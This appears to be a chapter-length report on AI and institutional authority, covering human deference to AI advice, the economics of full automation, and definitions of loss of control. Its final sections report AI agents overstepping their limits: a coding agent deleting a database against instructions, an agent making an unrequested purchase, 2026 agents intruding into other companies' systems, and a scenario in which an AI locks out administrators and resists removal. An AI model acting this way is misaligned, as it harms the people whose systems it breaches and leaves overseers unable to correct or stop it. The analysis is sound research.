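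Review is supposed to catch wrong advice, but the caseworkers were bad at catching it. On easy questions, an incorrect suggestion cut their accuracy by about two-thirds, so many of them wrongly answered questions that they would probably have got right alone. They also had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its accuracy and their opinion of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The second premise held for these caseworkers because they couldn't tell which suggestions to reject. A reviewer who could find even some of the errors without rejecting much good advice would do better than the chatbot.

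The premise about rivals fits some institutions much better than others. An army that waits for human approval might lose to one that doesn't, and so might a trading firm. But a court with slow judges can't lose its cases to a competitor, and a benefits office doesn't go bankrupt. Competition between countries could still put pressure on courts and benefits offices, since governments want their economies and armed forces to keep up.

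Political haste can have the same effect as competition. In early 2025, two staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience, and a documentary about a massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that DOGE adopted the chatbot's answers wholesale as its basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. DOGE's staff had formal authority and plenty of reason to doubt the answers, and no rival was forcing them to hurry.

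### Do people really defer to AI?

Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI. If the delegation argument is right, reviewers should end up approving nearly everything, but the experiments suggest a slightly different problem.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Some got advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from a biased one. The researchers found that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), describing the same research, concluded that human oversight isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may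 perpetuate it.

The professionals rejected 45% of the advice, but they didn't reject biased advice more often than fair advice, so their independence gave applicants little protection. Similarly, the caseworkers in Los Angeles reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. An institution could therefore cite thousands of overruled recommendations as proof of careful review even if its staff couldn't tell which ones deserved to be overruled. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, identifies the same problem in that field, where no one can tell from a log of approvals and rejections whether the reviewer distinguished good work from bad.

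Human oversight of AI also depends on how much effort it takes and how information is presented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants could correct an AI system's mistakes while labelling data. They were less likely to do so if a correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. Clearer displays may help less than designers hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a test of a new display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

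Some of this research probably exaggerates how readily professionals defer at work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias (relying too much on automated advice) in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task and no special knowledge of it. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Training may also reduce deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at the US Military Academy changed their answers in response to advice far less often than members of the public did.

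No client's benefits depended on the answers in the Los Angeles experiment, so the caseworkers might be more careful in their real jobs, though they might also be busier. Researchers have little evidence either way about AI agents, because most work on overseeing AI is either theoretical or uses artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out.

Short experiments also miss changes that build up over years. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, which leaves them less prepared to take over when they need to. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents now have this effect on the people who oversee them. A court or ministry could start with experienced reviewers and gradually replace them with people who have never done the work without AI.

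*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The aim was to find conversations that might lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The study covers private users rather than officials. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

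Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would still have about 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development. In 0.018% of all conversations, users showed signs of having already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it.

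Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether behaviour had changed or whether different people were giving ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up to these risky conversations more often than to others. If AI companies train their models to earn such ratings, they could encourage the deference that worries the researchers. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's own training tools and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such deference much.

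The low rates are some evidence that most people aren't already handing their judgement to AI. But the study doesn't count deference as harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. A councillor who approved a sound ordinance without understanding it might not appear in the figures, despite having given up real authority.

### Reasons to expect institutions to keep deciding

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to have time to adapt. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through society. People and organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit, and safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could have serious consequences. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because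 their owners had to redesign buildings and production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people will spend more of their work controlling AI, through methods such as audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access and approval of individual decisions.

The British civil service fits this picture so far. Only about 26% of civil servants say AI saves them more than an hour a week, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, although 71% expect it to change their jobs significantly within five years. AI's scientific achievements in 2026 don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor either, because their argument is mainly about adoption. AI companies' rapid revenue growth challenges it more, since revenue roughly indicates how much people use AI.

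Slow adoption inside government could also weaken an institution. If a bank adopts AI quickly and its regulator doesn't, the regulator has to supervise more activity with the same staff. But government use of AI doesn't always require formal adoption. Lee Spell asked ChatGPT for an ordinance without first reorganising Kingsland's government.

Institutions can use AI to check AI, which might solve the problem of volume. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this would increase *E*, the official's chance of being informed, without taking much more of the official's time. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) takes an early step in this direction by introducing a set of tests for tools that pick out which of a software agent's decisions a person most needs to verify. In Kingsland, a second chatbot could have listed every fee in the draft and its source, and the water superintendent could have objected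 before the vote.

People would still have to decide when to believe the second system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers with help from AI, and finds that it is hard to give useful help to someone who already knows that the AI is right most of the time. Two systems built from the same model might also make the same mistakes. The official would have more real authority if the second system were built independently, especially if the official chose what it checked for.

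Officials also have more to lose by signing something unread if they expect a court to treat an AI's answers as the government's own. In May 2026, a federal court ruled that DOGE's cancellation of the humanities grants was unconstitutional. The government had argued that ChatGPT merely provided context for its decisions. The court replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". But the court could only act afterwards, and the grants had ended the year before.

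Legitimacy doesn't depend on superior skill either. A financial adviser who would manage your money better than you do has no right to take it, and a parliament doesn't lose its right to set taxes because an AI system could design a more efficient tax. This is a good reason to expect institutions to keep their formal authority, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep real authority, since a parliament could legitimately pass a tax law that none of its members understood.

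The power to set goals may be harder to lose. The first premise of the delegation argument assumes that some advice is better than other advice, but nobody has an agreed standard for judging how much economic growth a country should give up to reduce inequality. Yet large goals contain smaller ones. Spell decided that Kingsland needed rules for data centres, but ChatGPT's draft included a particular water fee, which was also a choice about who should pay for what. AI can also influence the larger goals if officials ask it which options to consider. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) raises this concern about political leaders. Some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study went further and asked for moral verdicts, which they usually accepted.

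### The European Union in 2026

The European Union's AI Act is a test of whether a large institution can keep up with AI. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI models during negotiations. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules. It can evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

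The EU, by contrast, delayed its rules for high-risk AI. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, lending and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI inside products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. If AI capability doubled every three months, it would grow about 40-fold during the 16-month delay for hiring and lending systems. If it doubled yearly, it would grow 2.5-fold.

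The new powers show that the EU could still change its plans when the technology changed, although it took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement. They will give the Commission real authority only if its staff can evaluate the models without relying on the companies' own accounts. The decision to postpone the duties is evidence of slowness, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. But lawmakers still made that decision themselves, and they passed the amendment about eight months after the Commission proposed it.

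One of the postponed duties requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override it. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules give little indication of whether people can realistically meet them. In the Commission's own experiment, professionals making hiring and lending decisions followed the biased system as often as the fair one.

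## Whether the economy could stop needing human labour

An official who signs AI decisions without reading them still has a job and a salary. Most workers could end up in a similar position, earning wages for work that adds little to what the economy produces.

The labour claim is that the economy could stop needing people's work, so that output would keep growing even if everyone stayed at home. This could happen with full employment and no fall in wages, so it differs from the familiar worry that AI will take people's jobs. Three other changes would not be enough to make the claim true. People might lose their jobs to AI and find others that pay just as well. They might all stay employed but earn less. Their share of national income might fall even as their pay rose. For example, if wages went up by 10% while output doubled, a labour share of 60% would drop to 33%.

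### If computers could do every job

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo built a simple model of how the economy could stop needing human labour. He assumes that people learn how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, so the assumption is stronger than AGI in the usual sense. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

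In the model, people and computers can both contribute to any kind of work, and the total amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

Here *L* is the work people do, *Q* is the compute devoted to the same work, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one person. If *α* is 50, 100 units of compute do the work of two people. Before AGI, *α* is infinite for some kinds of work, because no amount of compute can do them. AGI makes *α* finite for every kind of work, although it may still be so high that hiring a person is cheaper.

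Restrepo divides work into two types. *Bottleneck* work is essential to growth, because output can't keep growing unless the economy keeps doing more of it or an extra hour of it keeps becoming more valuable. *Supplementary* work can stay at the same level for ever without holding back the rest of the economy. His possible bottlenecks include energy, science, logistics, decision-making and policing, while his supplementary examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, academic economics and the work of judges. These are only illustrations, but if he is right about judges, courts might keep their human staff because growth didn't depend on them.

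Computers eventually take over every bottleneck task. Suppose that only people repaired power lines, while computers did all the other essential work. As compute grew, the economy would produce more of everything except repairs, so an extra hour of repairs would become increasingly valuable. Since a machine could do that hour's work with a finite amount of compute, using one would eventually be worthwhile. A higher *α* would delay this but not prevent it.

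From then on, a person who repairs a power line frees the compute that would otherwise have done the job, and is worth exactly as much to the economy as that compute. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy, *H* is the compute that would replace the entire workforce, and *A* is what one unit of compute produces. Supplementary work that only people do adds a further amount, which doesn't grow with compute.

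A hypothetical economy can show why the change from multiplying to adding matters a great deal. It has 100 workers and two kinds of essential work, and its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of each kind of work done. One unit of compute can replace one worker.

| Compute | Work computers can do | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output if nobody worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
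| 100 | one kind | 100 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | both kinds | 100 | 0.5 | 50% | 50 |
| 900 | one kind | 300 | 1.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 900 | both kinds | 500 | 0.5 | 10% | 450 |
| 9,900 | one kind | 995 | 5.0 | 50% | 0 |
| 9,900 | both kinds | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1% | 4,950 |

As long as computers can do only one of the two kinds of work, the economy produces nothing without people, and wages rise as compute grows. Once computers can do both kinds, output grows much faster but wages stay at 0.5. With 9,900 units of compute, output would fall by only 1% if the entire workforce quit.

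### Why people would still earn wages

In the hypothetical economy with full automation, a worker earns exactly what it would cost to replace them with compute, and no employer would pay more. Wages don't fall to zero because compute is scarce, and any compute that replaces a worker can't be used for something else.

Comparative advantage is the principle in trade theory that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. By this principle, what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could still gain by trading with human workers. But Restrepo explains that the two sides wouldn't necessarily specialise in a way that leaves people with essential work. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods itself, and its own costs set their prices. Comparative advantage therefore ensures that people can sell their work for something,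 but not that they can live on the money or that the buyer would have trouble managing without them.

Some jobs might survive because automating them would waste compute. Restrepo suggests that compute might go to problems such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids instead, leaving much of today's labour market unchanged. But employers would automate these jobs if workers' pay reached the cost of replacing them, so pay would have a ceiling that didn't rise with the economy.

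Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as they did before. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce things the old way and add more to output than they did outside it. An efficient economy would already have made that change, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much as it would be inside.

This argument has two limits. The first is that Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. In the invented economy, workers would earn 0.5 each without any computers and the same after full automation. But they would earn 1.5 when computers could do only half the work, so moving from there to full automation would cut their pay by two-thirds. In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly doubt that moving from today's partial automation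 to full automation would necessarily benefit workers. They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. The second limit, which Restrepo acknowledges, is that a zone without AGI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy.

### How small labour's share could become

Even if wages held steady, labour's share of income would shrink as compute grew. The share can't exceed *H*/(*Q* + *H*), where *H* is the computing power of all human brains in the economy and *Q* is that of all computers. Restrepo uses a range of 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second for one person. If we take 10^16 and eight billion people, *H* is 8 × 10^25 operations per second. Labour's share would be at most 1/11, or about 9%, once computers had ten times that much computing power, and at most about 1% once they had a hundred times as much.

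Computers are still far from that point. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10^22 operations per second for the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. Capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold, or double about 16 times, to bring the limit down to 9%. Given Restrepo's range for the brain, the required capacity could be ten times lower or a hundred times higher.

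The brain may also be a poor guide to how much compute a job needs. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. If that reduced *α* equally for all work, the same chips could replace three times as many people each year as the year before.

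Press coverage has made the human contribution look much smaller than it is in Restrepo's model. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives 10^18 as the computing power of all human brains combined, but that is Restrepo's upper figure for one person.

Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed". Whether that is true depends on how far labour's share of income has fallen. If the share were 9%, losing half the workforce would reduce output by up to about 4.5%, as much as a severe recession. If it were 1%, output would fall by about half a per cent.

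### Wages that rise and then collapse

Wages could rise and then fall before the economy is fully automated. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over the simplest tasks first. Wages rise at first because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, which become more valuable as machines produce more of everything else. But displaced workers also crowd into this shrinking set of tasks. Eventually some of them have to do work that machines can also do, and a unit of labour then earns no more than a unit of capital.

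Wages can collapse before machines can do every task. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, where the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Soon afterwards they fall by about 85%, and labour has lost all its scarcity value by the time machines can do 91%. Workers who judged by their wages would have had little reason to worry until shortly before the fall.

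Investment pushes wages up, because firms that build more machines need more people for whatever the machines can't do. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In the simulation, if machines take 20 years to master every task, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are over, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. If machines need only five years, wages collapse after about three, which is half the time it took to bring "buy now, pay later" credit under the FCA's rules.

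Workers fare better in some scenarios. If AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones, wages can collapse and then start growing again, after about nine years in one simulation. If there are enough hard tasks and investment keeps up, wages can rise indefinitely. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, but the economy would forgo a growing share of output. Societies could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything.

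In both Korinek and Suh's model and Restrepo's, full automation ties wages to the cost of having machines do the work. The starting point of Korinek and Suh's simulations helps explain why their forecasts are bleaker. They begin with an economy where machines already do about 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income, so workers benefit from being scarce and can lose that benefit.

Restrepo also expects the path to depend on what holds automation back. If AI can already do the work but chips are scarce, firms automate gradually as they acquire more compute, and wages change smoothly. If chips are plentiful but the software is missing, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of a whole occupation, while workers in jobs that computers still can't do earn large temporary premiums. Lichtenberg sees a similar premium in data-centre construction, where workers earn about 32% more than on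 other building projects.

If companies had too few chips to use the new abilities widely, a capability jump might be less abrupt for workers than for regulators. A software intelligence explosion would weaken this protection, because more efficient software gets more work out of the same chips.

### What might keep people necessary

Restrepo's conclusion depends on *α* being finite for every essential task. Physical work may be the most obvious exception. Many things that people find easy, such as handling objects or walking over rough ground, take far more compute than things they find hard, such as mathematics. Bara adds this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, to Restrepo's model. If at least one essential physical task cannot be automated, labour keeps a positive share of income however much compute there is. The economy also still needs people, because growth depends on work that only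 they can do.

If the task is merely very expensive to automate, human labour stays necessary for longer but not permanently, though a delay of several decades would matter a great deal to the people who lived through it. In Bara's numerical example, physical and cognitive work matter equally. Computers take over the cognitive work after about 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92, and labour's share stays near 50% in between. These dates aren't realistic, because the example has only about half a million full-time workers and 22% annual growth in compute. Bara also assumes that some physical bottlenecks can never be automated, but doesn't identify any.

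People might also insist on human work for its own sake. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for. They add that people spend more of their income on healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer. If customers wanted humans to provide these services, demand for human work could grow with the economy. Restrepo doubts the preference would be so strong, and asks whether anyone would keep sick children from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

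Even if customers did prefer people, this would do more to protect workers' incomes than to make their labour necessary. Footballers, for example, could earn a fortune in an economy that would grow without them. Thompson and colleagues themselves point out that AI wouldn't have to do all human work for growth to continue, only enough kinds of it to keep output expanding.

Thompson and colleagues note that growth might also be limited by scarce materials that labour can't readily produce, such as rare earth minerals. That limit would do little to help workers. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply to their model, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if some tasks always remain for people. The shortage limits how many machines are worth building, so investment can't keep pace with automation. In a scenario where wages would otherwise have risen for ever, they peak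 after about ten years.

A shortage of compute would help workers more, because it would leave more of the essential work to them. Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing. In his model, using AGI for science adds to growth: if compute grew by 20% a year, output might grow by 30%, depending on how quickly new ideas became harder to find. But the model doesn't explain who pays for the chips or why they keep doing so.

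Thompson and colleagues give several reasons why growth in compute might slow. Performance per dollar improved by 48% a year for ordinary processors between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. The graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Some of their evidence about AI's abilities is now out of date, including a 16% score on a reasoning test in August 2025. Their argument about cost is less dated, since a firm won't automate a job just because it can. They cite an analysis of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for decades in work that AI could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

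Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that the projected US data centre expansion would cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That is larger, relative to the economy, than the booms that built America's canals, railways and highways. Five of the biggest technology companies are expected to invest more than their operations bring in during 2026, so they increasingly rely on leases and outside lenders. If investors stopped funding the expansion before AI could do the tasks that still require people, the economy would need human labour for longer.

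### Checking as the last human job

Even if AI could do every other task, someone might still have to check the results. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that human verification will become the main limit on growth. The cost of automating a task falls as compute gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. This would explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code became popular first, since people can judge their output in seconds, while weeks of work by an AI agent are much harder to check.

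Catalini and colleagues don't expect the growing need for human checkers to protect workers automatically, because the supply of good checkers may shrink at the same time. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs removes the training that produces senior reviewers. Experts also turn their knowledge into data that trains their replacements. Firms may also find it profitable to use unchecked work if someone else bears most of the risk.

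If firms can sell unchecked work, a lack of verification need not stop measured output from growing, even if much of that output isn't what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Hollow Economy". Human checkers would be needed for good results but not for GDP growth, and they would help only if they could find the errors, which the caseworkers in Los Angeles often failed to do.

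A law could make human verification a real limit on automation, for example by holding a named person liable for each important decision. People would then be needed because an institution required them, but only as long as it was able and willing to keep the rule. Thompson and colleagues worry that great inequality could give the owners of AI overwhelming political power, and that workers might then earn less than their work was worth.

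### Jobs and forecasts in 2026

The economy still needs people. In an analysis done mostly in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on the US labour market were "small and somewhat mixed". They saw some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Productivity growth had sped up, but most of that change began before today's AI tools spread. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

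So far, AI may have created more work than it has removed. The economist Jason Furman used a Federal Reserve model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3% (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). He estimated that construction and the accompanying stock market boom had together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The gains are modest because about three-quarters of the extra investment goes on imports. However, these estimates cover only the spending that AI has caused and leave out any work that AI does. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

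Forecasters expect larger effects later, though mostly well short of Restrepo's economy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists put the chance of very rapid progress by 2030 at 14%. In that scenario, AI could run companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots could do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was that the share of American adults in the labour force would fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half the drop. They expected the economy to grow by 3.5% a year, a fifth of the rate in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario. Their 80% range for growth was 1% to 7%.

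The change may affect office workers first. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which AI makes GDP 32% higher by 2030. In all its scenarios, employment shifts from cognitive occupations to other work. Wages grow more slowly in cognitive occupations than they would without AI, and faster in other work. Bara's model would predict roughly this pattern as long as physical work remained hard to automate.

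Experts and superforecasters expect AGI later than many AI companies do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave a median of 2047.

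To count as AGI in the survey, a system would have to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could still qualify if it cost five times as much as a person, but at that price most employers would keep the person. Such AGI could therefore arrive long before the economy stopped needing human labour.

It could also arrive sooner than the panel expects. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had been too cautious, especially superforecasters and the general public. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Within weeks, and before the survey closed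 in May, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

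## What loss of control means and how it differs from economic displacement

Losing jobs to AI and losing control of AI are different kinds of problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists effects on the labour market as a systemic risk, which arises when AI spreads through the economy. It lists loss of control as a malfunction, in the same group as chatbots that invent facts.

Economists can measure displacement by counting jobs or comparing wages. Loss of control is harder to measure, partly because researchers don't agree on what it is. An AI policy specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss-of-control events from public information, called the concept "poorly defined to date".

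### Control of AI or control of what people care about

Most definitions of loss of control concern people's power over an AI system. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition and lists possible causes from the Code, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking. RAND, an American research organisation, refers to situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

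Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them, a definition that doesn't mention AI. They point out that a farmer who can't cook will stay hungry however good the harvest is. Similarly, people might fully control an AI system and still not get what they need from it. People might also keep control of the things they care about, such as their food supply, without directly controlling every AI system involved. Chin and colleagues complain that other writers often assume that losing control of AI means losing control of the world, without explaining how one leads to the other.

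Suppose an AI system that runs a port fails, and its operators shut it down within a minute. They could stop it, so they haven't lost control in the EU Code's sense. But if nobody remembers how to run the port by hand and food deliveries stop for three months, the city has lost control of its food supply without the AI gaining control of anything. For Chin and colleagues, disruption alone can count as loss of control, and the AI that causes it can be far less capable than a superintelligence.

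Chin and colleagues' definition has the drawback of being very broad. A translator who loses her job to AI and can't find another may no longer be able to reach some of her goals. She has lost some control by this definition, even though the AI does exactly what its owner wants and most people would call her case economic displacement. Chin and colleagues partly address this by saying that control is always relative to a particular person or group and a particular level of goals, so the translator's loss doesn't mean that her country has lost control of its economy.

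Economic displacement and loss of control are easiest to tell apart at the level of a whole society. A society has lost control if its people can't collectively direct, correct or stop AI systems, or the social systems that AI runs.

### Does the loss have to last?

The definitions also differ on whether loss of control must be hard to reverse. In the Safety Report's summary, loss of control means that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The EU Code has no such condition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, point out that on a literal reading of the Code, people have already lost control several times. A coding agent deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest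 option. Neither case would meet the Safety Report's definition, because people had little trouble regaining control.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such small events, since the Code uses "systemic risk" only for things that could significantly affect the EU market. A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is even broader. Read literally, it could apply to an AI system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

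The Safety Report has a fuller definition, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on the difference between the two. A country that spent two years and a tenth of its income replacing an AI system would have suffered a disaster, but its parliament could hold an inquiry afterwards and pass new laws. It would never get the chance to do so if recovery were impossible.

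Because of these differences, two people could agree about what has happened, yet one could say that people are already losing control of AI and the other that no current system could cause such a loss.

### Active and passive loss

People can lose control of AI even if it never resists them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or face competitive pressure. For example, an official who approves all of an AI system's recommendations without reading them contributes to passive loss.

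*Assessing the Empirical Evidence* then considers only active loss caused by power-seeking AI, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That may be right, but it doesn't show that passive loss is easy to recover from. Even if an AI system would obey an order to stop, the people who depend on it may be unwilling to give that order while their rivals keep using their own systems.

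Passive loss can also occur when every component works properly. Using a method from safety engineering, Barrett and colleagues count control as lost once a whole system, including the people in it, moves outside safe limits. They stress that each AI might work exactly as its developers trained it to. Testing each AI separately could therefore miss the problem.

Barrett and colleagues treat the difference between active and passive loss of control separately from the difference between sudden and gradual loss, though the two are easy to confuse. An AI system that spent years quietly weakening the checks on it would cause an active but gradual loss. If a government put AI in charge of its air defences during a week of crisis and never took back control, the loss would be passive but sudden.

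### Apollo's scale

Stix and colleagues tried to bring some order to the subject by sorting scenarios according to severity and persistence. Severity depends on how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is the difficulty of stopping the harm once it has started. They propose three categories:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people eventually manage it, possibly at great cost.
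- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

To find out where researchers' concerns fall on this scale, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss of control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight of the 12 were bounded losses, and the other four were strict losses that ended in extinction. In one bounded scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and resists removal while hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline and begin a gradual recovery.

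Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, an American government threshold from 2011 adjusted for inflation. All 12 concrete scenarios were well above that line, so none was a deviation, and the researchers concluded that deviations shouldn't count as loss of control.

Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so each scenario gets the same score on both dimensions of the scale. The graph therefore cannot show a permanent loss of control that does little economic damage. If AI took over every important decision while national income doubled, the economic cost might even be negative.

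Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because of its "uncertain nature". Their scale is therefore a poor guide to whether institutions could become irrelevant, since a parliament might lose all its influence without anyone dying or the economy shrinking. In principle, though, such an outcome could belong at the top of the scale, whose upper boundary they describe as the point where humanity completely loses control over its future. People could still be alive and well fed at that point. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* explicitly includes the "complete marginalization of humanity" among outcomes that people might never be able to reverse.

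### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) puts the number of rogue agents in the hundreds. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that agents operated by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems.

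*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announces the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, on the OpenAI incident. Researchers had long warned that loss of control would require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

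People halted the incident, so its persistence was low. It was a deviation on Apollo's scale, unless it did more than about $1.4 billion of damage. It also doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition, because people had a way to regain control and used it. But it fits a literal reading of the EU Code, since OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its agents while they were breaking into another company.

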